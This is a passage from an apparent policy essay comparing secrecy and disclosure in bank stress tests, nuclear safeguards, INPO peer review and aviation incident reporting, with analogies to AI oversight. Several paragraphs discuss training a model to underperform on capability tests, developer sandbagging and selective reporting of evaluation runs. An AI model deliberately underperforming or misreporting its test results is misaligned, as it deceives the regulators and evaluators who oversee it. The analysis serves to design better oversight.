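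Banks also revise their models for good reasons, so a lower forecast doesn't prove manipulation. But the pattern remained after Niepmann and Stebunovs allowed for changes in the riskiness of the banks' loans. The model revisions also tended to reduce projected losses more in larger portfolios, where a lower loss rate helps a bank most, and the banks that adjusted most had generally started with the more accurate models. The evidence is still indirect, and the models' overall accuracy stayed about the same or improved slightly, because banks whose earlier forecasts had been too low tended to raise them.

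Investors recognized that the model changes had not made the banks safer, but this did little to discourage banks from making them. When the EBA released the results, shares rose more at banks whose model changes had reduced their projected losses more. The cost of insuring against those banks' default also rose more, when it should have fallen if investors had believed the banks were safer. Niepmann and Stebunovs conclude that investors expected supervisors to require less capital, which would let the banks pay larger dividends but leave their lenders less protected.

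In this case publication helped outsiders detect the understatement, but only two years later, after shareholders had rewarded it. Supervisors may also have focused on the wrong banks. Models improved more at banks with thin capital buffers, which suggests that supervisors had checked those banks more closely, while models at stronger banks tended to get worse. Prescott's advice on auditing would have had supervisors check the stronger banks more closely instead.

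Philippon and colleagues, whose method Niepmann and Stebunovs borrowed, had earlier judged the European tests more favourably. They found that the 2011 and 2014 results were informative, and they found no bias towards banks of a particular size or ownership type. But results that are informative on average can still be badly wrong about an individual bank.

Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank, passed the July 2011 test with a projected core capital ratio of 10.4% after the imaginary recession, more than twice the 5% pass mark. In October the Belgian, French and Luxembourg governments had to break it up and guarantee its borrowing. Dexia had financed long-term loans and government bonds with short-term borrowing, and its lenders stopped renewing their loans. The EBA's test measured whether a bank had enough capital to absorb losses, and included little assessment of whether it could keep borrowing.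 Dexia could therefore have answered every question honestly and still passed. Publishing the result may have done harm by giving depositors and investors official grounds for confidence in a bank that was about to fail.

### The argument for hiding the model

Investors learn about a bank from its stress test results, which come out after the bank has chosen its loans and submitted its data. But if the supervisor publishes its model, the bank can see, before choosing its loans, which risks the supervisor underestimated. Similarly, an AI developer that saw a capability test in advance could train its model to do badly on those particular questions.

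Tarullo, then a Fed governor, warned in 2016 that full disclosure of the models "would permit firms to game the system". A bank could buy assets that the model wrongly treated as safe, reducing its projected losses without reducing its risk. In *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, Leitner and Williams (2020) formally modeled both this problem and the drawbacks of secrecy.

In their model, a bank chooses between a safe asset and a risky one. The bank knows how the risky asset would perform in a crisis, but the regulator's model gives only a rough estimate. The bank would always prefer the risky asset, because others bear part of the cost of a crisis. If the bank buys it and the estimate is too low, the bank fails the test, has to switch to the safe asset and suffers a penalty, such as a fall in its share price.

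Suppose the risky asset would earn the bank $6 million if it passes. The regulator's model passes a truly dangerous asset 30% of the time and a sound one 70% of the time. If the bank can't see the model, its expected gain from buying a dangerous asset when failure costs $5 million is 0.3 × 6 − 0.7 × 5 = −1.7. The other cases follow in the same way:

| Asset | Chance of passing | Expected gain if failure costs $5m | Expected gain if failure costs $20m |
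|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 30% | −1.7 | −12.2 |
| Sound | 70% | +2.7 | −1.8 |

When failure costs $5 million, secrecy works well because the bank buys the sound asset and avoids the dangerous one. If the regulator revealed its estimate first, the bank would buy the dangerous asset in the 30% of cases where the model mistakenly passes it. But when failure costs $20 million, secrecy leads the bank to avoid the sound asset too. Banks have complained for years that they can't prepare properly for a test they can't see.

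The regulator can fix this by making the secret test easier. Suppose sound assets now pass 90% of the time and dangerous ones 50%. The cautious bank then expects to gain 3.4 from the sound asset and to lose 7 on the dangerous one, so it chooses correctly in both cases. Leitner and Williams prove that if the regulator can set the pass mark freely, complete secrecy is always better than complete disclosure.

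The result can change when banks differ and all face the same pass mark. Under the easier test, a bank that loses only $5 million by failing expects to gain 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 5 = $0.5 million from the dangerous asset, so it buys the asset. A pass mark low enough for the cautious bank is therefore too low for this one. If banks differ enough, full disclosure is better. Leitner and Williams also find that partial disclosure, such as telling banks only whether an estimate is above a certain level, can be better than complete secrecy.

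In the late 2010s, Barr says, some banks gamed the tests by buying short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the test. The contracts were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely, and they cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. They would have offered little real protection, because renewing them would have become prohibitively expensive as a downturn began. Supervisors eventually dealt with the practice. The banks did this without seeing the full models, since they could guess the general shape of the scenario, so secrecy had limited gaming but not prevented it.

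### The case for letting outsiders check it

Keeping stress-test models secret protects the test, but it also hides the supervisor's mistakes. In *A regulatory stress test to-do list*, Kupiec objects that outsiders can't verify the accuracy of confidential models. Kupiec also uses data on the 2008 crisis to argue that opaque and inaccurate models can misdirect banks' resources. Outsiders may also suspect favouritism. Niepmann and Stebunovs cite a 2015 study by Bird and colleagues, which found that the Fed appeared to bias projected capital ratios upwards for large banks and downwards for poorly capitalised ones.

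The Federal Reserve gave similar reasons when it proposed to publish its models. Academics, analysts and banks could suggest improvements, and the public could judge whether the tests were fair. A bank would also know in advance how much capital a new line of business would require, which might make it more willing to lend.

Barr replies that banks have the most reason to study the models and little reason to report a mistake that helps them. Bank lawyers will object if a published model sets the loss rate on commercial property too high, but if the rate is too low, the banks can keep quiet and lend more. Comments could therefore push capital requirements down year after year, even if every comment were accurate. Academics might point out mistakes that favor the banks, but they have less money at stake and can't see the banks' loan data.

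Barr also worries that a published model is hard to change. His example is the stress testing of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored mortgage companies that the government had to take over in 2008. He says their test became formulaic and missed the growing risks.

Independent economists could check the Fed's models under a confidentiality agreement. They would probably find many of the errors without revealing the models to the banks, but the public would have to trust the economists, and the banks would still complain that they couldn't plan.

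### The Fed publishes its models

The Fed moved towards openness in stages. Until 2018 it gave only a broad description of its models. In 2019 it began releasing some equations and showing how the models treated hypothetical loan portfolios. In December 2024 it announced that it would seek public comment on the models and scenarios, and bank trade associations sued it the same month. According to Hintze (2026), they complained that opaque models had produced volatile results.

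On October 24, 2025, the Fed published the models' equations, variables and coefficients and asked for comments. It also proposed to publish full documentation every year and to answer comments on any material change before using it. Under the proposal, the Fed would publish draft scenarios by October 15, final scenarios by February 15 and model documentation by May 15 (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2025). A change would count as material if it moved any bank's projected capital ratio by at least 0.2 percentage points, or the average by at least 0.1.

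Barr, still a member of the Fed's board, voted against the proposal. In his *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025), he objected that the Fed had released the models before asking whether it should, and could not take the information back if public comments showed that disclosure was a mistake. He also pointed out that the Fed acknowledged in the proposal that gaming would increase but did not estimate how much capital would be lost as a result.

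The Fed planned to change several of the models at once. Barr calculated that the new models for credit, market and operational losses would have raised projected capital ratios by about one percentage point in the 2024 or 2025 test, or $115 billion of capital. The Fed expected changes to its revenue model to offset most of this increase. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the revenue model would rely on the banking industry's own estimates of some income and expenses, and banks would benefit from optimistic estimates. This would introduce some of the self-reporting that weakened the European tests.

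In February 2026 the Fed settled the year's scenarios but decided to leave capital buffers unchanged until 2027. Bloomberg's *Fed Unveils Stress Test Criteria as Agency Overhauls Exams* (2026) quotes Vice Chair Bowman, who said the delay would let the Fed "correct any deficiencies" in the models after reading the comments. Barr dissented again in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* (2026). He objected that the freeze kept buffers at outdated levels and that the Fed had made changes that weakened the test while leaving out others that would have kept it realistic.

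Campbell (2026) reported in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* that the 32 banks in the June test lost less capital in total than in any test since the Fed reformed the system in 2020. We would expect this if Barr's criticism is right, but stronger banks or a milder scenario could also explain it.

The Fed's board approved its final stress test rules on September 30, 2026, by six votes to one, according to Campbell (2026) in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. Barr cast the dissenting vote. The Fed will seek comments every year on its scenarios and on material changes to its models, and will average each bank's results over two years. The averaging starts in 2028 so that it includes only results from models on which the public has had a chance to comment, according to 鲍 in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, a Chinese-language news article. The Fed expects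 the changes to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing their overall level. Banks with large trading businesses will face two different market shocks, and the worse result will count, which should make it harder for them to pass by hedging against a single shock.

In September 2025, Barr had instead proposed that the Fed keep the models private, continue to publish each bank's results, and stop using those results to set capital requirements automatically. The Fed would set higher fixed requirements in their place. A bank would then gain much less from gaming the test, although it would still want to look strong to investors. But supervisors would have to decide when a bad result called for action, and at Silicon Valley Bank they had been slow to act on what they knew.

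## Nuclear safeguards: confidential declarations checked by inspectors

Nuclear inspectors, like bank examiners, start from a confidential report by the party they are checking, but they can also check it by measuring the material themselves. Almost every country without nuclear weapons has agreed to declare its uranium and plutonium to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which keeps most of what its inspectors learn secret.

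American law uses a confusingly similar term, "Safeguards Information", for the security details of nuclear plants, such as alarm positions and the guards' plans for resisting an attack. Congress created the category in 1980 to keep these details from attackers. A reader needs a background check and a work-related reason to see the material, and anyone who leaks it risks civil or criminal penalties. Nobody expects this secrecy to make plant operators more candid, so it has little bearing on whether self-reports are accurate. The secrecy can also hide a weak guard force from the plant's neighbours, who have to trust the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects American plants, to notice.

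### What a state declares and what inspectors can check

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, each member state without nuclear weapons signs a safeguards agreement covering all its peaceful nuclear material. The IAEA's model text for these agreements requires the state to run a national accounting system, divided into "material balance areas" that are often single plants or parts of plants. Operators measure what enters and leaves each area, take inventory periodically and estimate how wrong their measurements could be. The state sends these accounts and information about each facility's design to the IAEA.

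Inspectors compare the accounts with the plant's operating records, count and weigh material, and take samples for laboratory analysis. They also install cameras and seals for when they are away. An electronic seal records each opening, so inspectors may not need to measure the contents again if it has stayed closed.

The IAEA's safeguards glossary lists ways that a state might cheat: understating what a plant receives, overstating what it discards, borrowing material from another site for the day of the inspection, or replacing real fuel with dummies. Inspectors can counter most of these methods. For example, spent reactor fuel glows faintly blue under water, so an inspector with a special viewer can look into a storage pool and tell real fuel from dummies.

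The model agreement also limits the inspectors. A state can reject an individual inspector, and the agency may request only the minimum information it needs. If a state considers a plant's design especially sensitive, it can require inspectors to read the documents on its own premises. American bank examiners have begun to handle the most sensitive bank records similarly.

The agency may not share what it learns with any other state, organisation or person, except for details that its staff and its 35-country Board of Governors need for their work. It may publish summaries of the material under safeguards only if the board decides to and the states concerned agree. The text mentions protecting "commercial and industrial secrets", which is a different reason for secrecy from Prescott's concern about banks' candour. A government with nothing to hide about weapons might still refuse to let foreign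 inspectors into its most advanced factories if competitors could read their notes.

The agency reports its conclusions every year. For a state that has accepted the widest inspections, the best conclusion is that all its nuclear material remained in peaceful use. Detailed reports on difficult cases go to the board marked "For official use only". The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), on Iran, has this marking. Some marked reports still become public, including the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), which is on the agency's website. In its *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (d)* (2026), the European Union asked for a later report to be made public too. Outsiders therefore usually learn the agency's conclusion about a country but see much less of the evidence, unless the case is difficult.

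### The accounting equation

At the end of each accounting period, inspectors compare the material that should be in a plant with the material that is there. They call the difference "material unaccounted for":

opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock = material unaccounted for

Suppose a plant starts the year with 120 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships out 35 kg. Its books should show 125 kg. If staff find only 123.5 kg, then 1.5 kg is unaccounted for (120 + 40 − 35 − 123.5).

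Someone may have stolen the 1.5 kg, or it may be stuck in the pipes. It may also never have existed, because every measurement is slightly wrong. If a plant handles only sealed items that staff can count, such as complete fuel assemblies, the discrepancy should be exactly zero. A plant that handles powders and liquids almost never gets zero, and sometimes it appears to have gained material.

The IAEA expects a plutonium fuel factory to balance its plutonium accounts with a standard error of about 0.5%, and a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from spent fuel, to do so with an error of about 1%. The agency compares possible losses with a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material from which it can't rule out that someone could make a bomb. For plutonium, this is 8 kg, including processing losses while making the bomb.

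The table applies these figures to the factory in the example, which handled 160 kg, and to a hypothetical reprocessing plant that handles 8,000 kg a year. It assumes that inspectors set their alarm threshold so that an honest plant would exceed it by chance 5% of the time.

| | Fuel factory | Reprocessing plant |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium handled | 160 kg | 8,000 kg |
| Standard error | 0.8 kg | 80 kg |
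| Alarm level | 1.3 kg | 132 kg |
| Chance of an alarm if 8 kg is missing | Almost 100% | 6% |
| Loss that would trigger an alarm 95% of the time | 2.6 kg | 263 kg |

At the fuel factory, the missing 1.5 kg is just enough to trigger an alarm. Even if nothing had been stolen, the accounts would show a loss at least that large about 3% of the time, so inspectors would investigate but couldn't yet accuse anyone. They would almost certainly notice the loss of 8 kg of plutonium, enough for one bomb. At the reprocessing plant, the theft of 8 kg would raise the chance of an alarm only from 5% to 6%. A thief would have to take enough for about 33 bombs before the yearly accounts were likely to reveal it.

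Closing the accounts more often makes a sudden theft easier to detect. If the reprocessing plant did so every month, each balance would cover about 670 kg, and the chance of catching the theft of 8 kg in a single month would rise to about one in three. But a patient thief could take 0.7 kg a month and hide each theft within the measurement error. Inspectors call this "diversion into MUF" (material unaccounted for). The agency therefore also relies on cameras and seals, which can reveal someone removing plutonium however uncertain the accounts are.

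The model agreement requires the agency to state how accurate its figure for missing material is. Readers can use that statement to judge how weak the test is. Someone who learned only that the reprocessing plant had "passed" might think inspectors had ruled out the theft of 8 kg.

### Iraq, North Korea and undeclared material

The equation works only for material a state has declared. During the 1980s, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared facilities and reported no diversion. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope used in bombs. Iraq had done some of the work at Tuwaitha, in undeclared buildings next to the ones inspectors had been visiting for years.

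In a later brochure, the IAEA acknowledged that it had focused mainly on what states declared. The accounts of Iraq's declared material were a poor guide to its intentions, and measuring that material more accurately wouldn't have helped. Inspectors got the access they needed only after Iraq lost the Gulf War.

In 1992 North Korea falsely declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990, a claim that inspectors could expose with a laboratory test. They took samples from the equipment and the waste, and laboratories tested these for americium, an element that builds up in plutonium as one of its isotopes decays. Separating plutonium removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since can be used to date the separation. The isotope has a half-life of about 14 years, so about 5% of it has turned into americium one year after separation, and between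 13% and 14% after three years.

If North Korea had told the truth, all the samples should have given the same date. Instead, they pointed to several operations over different years, and the waste didn't match the plutonium that North Korea had shown the inspectors. The agency asked to visit two sites where it suspected North Korea had stored more waste. North Korea refused and in March 1993 announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The laboratory had proved the declaration false, but without the visits, inspectors couldn't establish how much plutonium was missing.

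Both cases persuaded the agency to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct. It began a reform programme in 1993, and in May 1997 its board approved the Model Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that each state can choose to sign. A state that signs must also report activities such as uranium mining, research that uses no nuclear material, and the manufacture of sensitive equipment. Inspectors can visit more places, often with a day's notice or less, and take swabs to look for traces of undeclared work.

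If a state accepts the protocol and the agency finds no sign of undeclared material anywhere in the country, the agency can then inspect some declared plants less intensively. Because the agency does this only after its own inspectors have looked for contrary evidence, the practice need not contradict Prescott's advice to audit most intensively the banks that report low risk. The regulator in Prescott's analysis starts with little more than the bank's word.

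### Iran in 2025 and 2026

Inspectors also detected uranium at several undeclared sites in Iran. Western officials suspect the traces come from a secret weapons programme that lasted until 2003, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). Iran maintains that its nuclear programme is entirely peaceful. In June 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations for failing to cooperate with the investigation.

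On June 12, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but that morning Israel began a bombing campaign, which the United States later joined. A confidential IAEA report that reached the press in November 2026 shows the agency still didn't know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026).

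Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in late June 2025 under a law passed by its parliament, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). By November, inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites, the IAEA (2025) told its board. They stopped all work in Iran in February 2026 because of a new war. Around the start of June, they returned to the Bushehr power plant but to none of the other declared facilities, the IAEA (2026) reported. Bushehr was also the only place they inspected in the quarter before the board's November meeting, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear* (2026).

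The most dangerous material inspectors can't check is about 440 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, which contains up to 264 kg of the isotope uranium-235. For highly enriched uranium, the IAEA defines a "significant quantity", roughly enough for one bomb, as 25 kg of that isotope, so the stock is enough for about ten bombs. The IAEA estimates in its glossary that a state with everything prepared could turn a pure compound of such uranium into metal bomb parts in one to three weeks. By November 2026, inspectors had not seen the stock for about 17 months.

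In June 2022, Iran removed the cameras and other equipment that the IAEA had installed under the 2015 nuclear deal. As a result, the IAEA (2025) does not expect ever to re-establish a complete count of the centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, that Iran has made. Inspectors can still weigh a stock of uranium years later if Iran shows them all of it, but they can't go back and observe how many centrifuges a factory produced.

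On September 9, 2026, the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time since 2006. Russia and China voted against the move and can veto any action by the council, so action is unlikely, according to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Inspectors can reveal that a government is refusing to cooperate, but other governments must decide whether to act.

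Iran's ambassador, Najafi (2026), opposed the referral in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*. He argued that the attacks had made safe access impossible and that the agency had itself withdrawn its inspectors for safety reasons. He added that the agency had never reported the diversion of even "one gram" of material in Iran. The United States and three European governments replied that no technical reason now prevented inspectors from visiting the damaged sites, and that the inspectors had long been ready to return.

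Najafi has a good point about the fighting, but danger to inspectors does not explain why Iran hasn't sent the updated written account of its uranium that the EU and others have requested. His point about the missing gram is weaker, because inspectors who can't see 440 kg of uranium can't report that someone has moved it. The lack of proven diversion is therefore not very reassuring.

Iran may have another reason to withhold a written account. The agency sends its confidential reports on Iran to its member states, which include the two countries that bombed it. The uranium's location would be useful to an air force as well as to an inspector. There is no evidence that Israel chose its targets because of the Isfahan declaration, but any government would remember that the bombs fell the day after it. In Prescott's terms, the cost of honesty had risen greatly, and the agency's promise of confidentiality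 could do little to lower it because Iran's enemies received the reports.

### Secret ratings for American nuclear plants

American nuclear operators have their own confidential system, in which companies inspect one another. The industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it.

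INPO sends a team to each plant roughly every two years. The team includes engineers on loan from other companies, who watch crews at work, question staff and look for bad habits as well as broken rules. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. The plant's managers and the company's chief executive get the full report. NRC staff may read it, but INPO doesn't publish the report or the rating.

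Chief executives learn one another's ratings at a closed annual meeting, where an executive whose plant has done badly has to face the people who run all the others. They have a strong interest in the problem, since executives came to believe after Three Mile Island that another serious accident at any plant might turn the public against all of them. Joseph Rees titled his 1994 history of INPO *Hostages of Each Other* after this shared danger.

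A poor rating can also cost money. The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires its members to belong to INPO and considers their ratings when it sets premiums. Unlike the market reaction that Prescott feared for banks, this penalty comes from a small group of informed insiders, and customers, investors and journalists don't learn the rating. Managers still have a reason to hide faults from the team, but its members know where to look because they run similar equipment themselves.

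For years, INPO criticised the management of Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, and got little response. In March 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's directors bluntly that senior management was at fault, and the company replaced its leaders. Rees concludes that INPO's influence depended on the NRC, which could close a plant if private persuasion failed.

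American plants improved after 1979. In 1980 they produced less than 60% of the electricity they could have produced running continuously at full power, and since the early 2000s they have produced about 90%. INPO probably helped, but the NRC also tightened its rules in the 1980s, and stronger companies later bought many of the weaker plants. No comparable group of plants operated without INPO, so its contribution is hard to measure.

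### The court case over INPO's reports

INPO also studies equipment failures and mistakes at its members' plants, and it gave the NRC copies of these studies on the condition that the commission keep them private. In 1984, the Critical Mass Energy Project, a group that campaigned on nuclear safety, requested them under the Freedom of Information Act. The Act lets agencies withhold confidential commercial information, and the two sides spent years arguing over whether the studies qualified.

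In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), the federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the commission by seven votes to four. The court distinguished between information the government requires and information a company volunteers. To keep required information secret, an agency had to show that release would cause harm, for example by giving competitors a substantial advantage. Volunteered information could stay secret if the company would not normally release it. The judges reasoned that a company can stop volunteering information, and the government would then lose it.

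The campaigners objected that the NRC could have ordered INPO to hand over the studies. They argued that by accepting them as voluntary submissions instead, the commission could withhold information from the public that it had the power to demand. The majority replied that the Act does not require an agency to use its powers in whatever way makes the most information public.

The court's reasoning resembles Prescott's argument and has the same weakness. The court assumed that INPO would write less candid reports, or stop sending them, if the public could read them. That is plausible, since INPO depends on plant staff to describe their own mistakes. But the ruling also gave companies a reason to prefer voluntary arrangements over binding rules, because a report submitted voluntarily was easier to keep secret than the same report submitted under a legal requirement.

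The Supreme Court largely removed that difference in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). It held that commercial information is confidential at least when the owner keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. A company no longer has to show that publication would cause it substantial competitive harm, even if the law required it to submit the information.

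### Davis-Besse: a false account of an inspection

In 2001, the NRC learned that metal tubes passing through the lids of some reactors were cracking. The cooling water contains boric acid, which can eat through ordinary steel if it leaks. The commission asked operators to describe their inspections and wanted those running the plants at highest risk to examine the tubes by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which ran the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, asked to wait until it refuelled the reactor in the spring.

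Company staff told the commission that earlier inspections had covered the lid well enough to rule out serious trouble. In fact, thick deposits of boric acid had hidden parts of the lid from inspectors. NRC staff had drafted an order to close the plant but accepted a compromise, and the plant ran until February 16, 2002.

In March, workers found that acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football through the steel lid. Only a stainless steel lining less than a centimetre thick was still holding back the water, which is at about 150 times atmospheric pressure when a reactor is operating. If the lining had burst, the plant's emergency systems would have had to keep the core from overheating.

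The plant stayed shut for two years, and the NRC fined FirstEnergy $5.45 million. In 2006, the company admitted that employees had knowingly misled the commission, and it paid another $28 million to avoid prosecution. Juries later convicted two former employees. The penalties and closure cost far more than FirstEnergy could have saved by delaying the inspection by a few weeks. But nobody at the company knew about the hole when it chose to delay. Its staff had misled the NRC about how thorough their earlier inspections were.

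Besides the company's letters, the NRC had its own inspectors working full-time at the plant, an arrangement others have proposed for AI companies. Its staff also had access to photographs from 2000 that showed rust-coloured deposits running down from the lid. The commission's inspector general concluded that concern about the cost to FirstEnergy had influenced the decision to let the plant keep running. INPO's visiting teams had not found the damage either. Much of the correspondence was public, but an outsider couldn't tell from it that the descriptions of earlier inspections were false.

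### What inspectors could count at an AI company

The accounting equation works because any plutonium missing from a plant must be somewhere else, provided the measurements are right. A model's dangerous capabilities can't be weighed and aren't conserved in this way. A developer can make a model better at hacking with a few days of extra training, without any delivery that an inspector could record. A thief who copies the model's weights leaves the originals in place, so a stocktake finds nothing missing.

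Measurement errors in nuclear inspections also differ from those in AI testing. A scale may read too high or too low, so inspectors can average several readings, but weak elicitation almost always makes a model's score too low. If three teams test the same model on the same hacking tasks and get 40%, 52% and 70%, the average of 54% is a poor estimate, because the model can do at least 70% and a fourth team might show that it can do more. An independent test can therefore prove that a developer's figure was too low, but not that it captures everything the model can do.

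Inspectors could still count some of the work that produces a report. Suppose a developer's servers recorded 50 runs of a test on biological weapons. The developer describes 31 of them in its system card and shows that another 12 crashed. An inspector could then ask to see the results of the remaining seven. This would help expose selective reporting, but it wouldn't reveal that the developer had made little effort on all 50 runs.

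Inspectors could also compare the computing time available to a developer with the time it can account for. If its chips could have supplied 100 million hours and it can explain only 90 million, the missing 10 million might have gone into an undeclared model. But the developer could rent chips elsewhere, much as Iraq enriched uranium outside the declared buildings. Computing time is also only a rough guide to danger, because better methods can produce a stronger model from the same number of hours. These checks would need something like the Additional Protocol, giving inspectors the right to ask about models and computers that the developer left out of its declaration. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) cites IAEA inspections among its precedents for placing evaluators inside AI companies.

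INPO's peer review would be harder to copy. Engineers from a rival developer could judge a test better than most officials, but they would also see techniques that were very valuable to their own employer. In 1979, most American electricity companies had local monopolies, so an engineer from Georgia could advise a plant in Ohio without the two companies competing for customers. AI developers have some reason to worry about one another's accidents, since a disaster at one company could bring strict rules for all. But they also gain when a rival has to delay a release, which gives a peer reviewer a reason to be too harsh, or to suspect that other reviewers will be.

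Davis-Besse may be the closest parallel to developer sandbagging. A developer could likewise tell a regulator that its staff had tested a model thoroughly when they had given up early, and the developer itself might not know what a proper test would have found. At Davis-Besse, investigators could check FirstEnergy's claims against photographs and videos its staff had taken during earlier inspections. An AI regulator could do the same only if the developer had to keep its test records, including instructions to staff, failed runs and decisions to stop, even after the system card was finished.

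## Pilots' confidential reports and factories' public reports

American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes in confidence since 1976, and American factories have had to publish their toxic emissions since the late 1980s. Evidence like the photographs from Davis-Besse is rare in both fields, because pilots are seldom photographed misreading a chart and few factories measure every chemical leaving their chimneys. Both schemes therefore depend heavily on whether the people writing the reports have reason to be honest and careful.

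### Why pilots report to NASA

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Dulles Airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a controller's clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), no system existed for passing such details to pilots at other airlines.

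In the spring of 1975, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which writes and enforces the safety rules, opened a reporting scheme and promised not to punish most people who used it. Linda Connell, who later ran the scheme's successor, said in AOPA's *Safety through confidentiality* that the FAA received no reports in six months. It may have received a few, since Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, says that reports later increased about tenfold. Pilots' groups distrusted the FAA because they believed it had manipulated or omitted data from an earlier study of near collisions. According to Connell, the airline pilots' union told the FAA that someone else had to receive the reports.

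The FAA turned to NASA, which does aviation research and has no power to punish pilots. NASA opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) on April 15, 1976, and the FAA still pays for it.

A pilot fills in a form with a detachable strip for name and contact details. Two analysts screen each report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. They may telephone the pilot to clarify a point. They then date-stamp the strip and return it without keeping a copy, so the pilot holds the only proof of filing. The analysts also remove the names of people and airlines and often replace the airport's code with "ZZZ". NASA destroys the original and puts some of the edited reports, about 7% of the total in Connell's time, in a public database.

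To avoid conflicts of interest, NASA does not let the programme's analysts and managers work for the FAA or an airline at the same time. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) records no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management. Confidentiality does not cover reports of crimes and accidents, which NASA forwards to the authorities with the names attached.

Bank supervisors keep the contents of their reports secret, whereas NASA publishes pilots' reports but hides who wrote them, even from the regulator. Hiding the author is possible because the United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots, and their accounts of a missed altitude are much alike.

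### Confidentiality and immunity are separate inducements

Hiding a pilot's name doesn't stop the FAA from learning about a violation in some other way, for example from a controller who saw it on radar. The FAA therefore offers pilots a second protection. If it discovers the violation independently, it will not fine the pilot or suspend the pilot's licence, provided that four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
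- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that he or she reported to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of when he or she should have noticed it.

The FAA can still record the violation, which leaves the pilot without this protection for the next five years. It can also dispute that the violation was inadvertent. The law firm Shackelford describes a case in which the board that hears pilots' appeals ruled that a pilot's violation was neither deliberate nor inadvertent.

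William Reynard, an earlier director of the system, gave each protection a name. "Use immunity" means that the FAA can't use the report against the pilot. "Transactional immunity" means that the pilot escapes a penalty in exchange for reporting. In *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, Reynard considered only use immunity essential and thought a reporting system might succeed without waiving penalties.

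The general model of self-reporting in Kaplow and Shavell's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994) helps explain why. In the model, an enforcer examines people who stay silent with probability p and fines the violators it finds an amount s. Anyone who confesses pays a smaller amount, r, and is not examined. A violator who cares only about money confesses if r is no more than p × s, the expected fine for staying silent. Prescott's model of bank examinations uses the same comparison.

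Consider a pilot who strays into restricted airspace by accident. The chance that the FAA will find out without a report is 20%, and a suspension would cost the pilot $10,000, so silence has an expected cost of $2,000. Suppose also that the pilot thinks there is a 30% chance that the FAA would refuse to waive the penalty. The cost of reporting then depends on both the recipient and the promise:

| Who receives the report | Does the FAA promise a waiver? | Expected cost of reporting |
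|---|---|---|
| FAA | No | $10,000 |
| FAA | Yes | 0.3 × $10,000 = $3,000 |
| NASA | No | 0.2 × $10,000 = $2,000 |
| NASA | Yes | 0.2 × 0.3 × $10,000 = $600 |

With these invented figures, a distrustful pilot would not report to the FAA even with a promise of immunity, which fits what happened in 1975. Reporting to NASA instead adds no risk, because the FAA learns nothing from the report, so a pilot who wants to help others can do so safely. The waiver gives even a selfish pilot a reason to report, worth $1,400 in this example.

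Kaplow and Shavell also consider how leniency affects behaviour. If r equals p × s, the same people break the rule as before, and the enforcer saves the cost of examining those who confess. If r is much lower, more people break the rule because they can confess and face a smaller penalty. The enforcer still has to do some checking, because if p were zero, nobody would fear being penalised for staying silent, and people would confess only if r were also zero.

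### The dispute over immunity in 1979

The original waiver was much broader. If anyone reported an incident on time, the FAA waived penalties for everyone involved. In March 1979, FAA head Langhorne Bond announced that he would abolish the waiver and keep only the confidentiality. He told Congress that the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977 but had to abandon another 116 because of the waiver. He said that at least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file one whenever they might have come close to a violation. Kaplow and Shavell later described this problem, in which people lose so little by confessing that the penalty stops deterring anyone.

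Congressman John Burton, who led the committee overseeing the FAA, found that the damage was smaller than Bond claimed. About 28% of the abandoned cases failed because the FAA didn't ask NASA within 45 days whether anyone had filed a report. Pilots' groups predicted that pilots would stop filing reports without the waiver, but some of the groups' leaders apparently didn't realise that Bond meant to keep the reports confidential.

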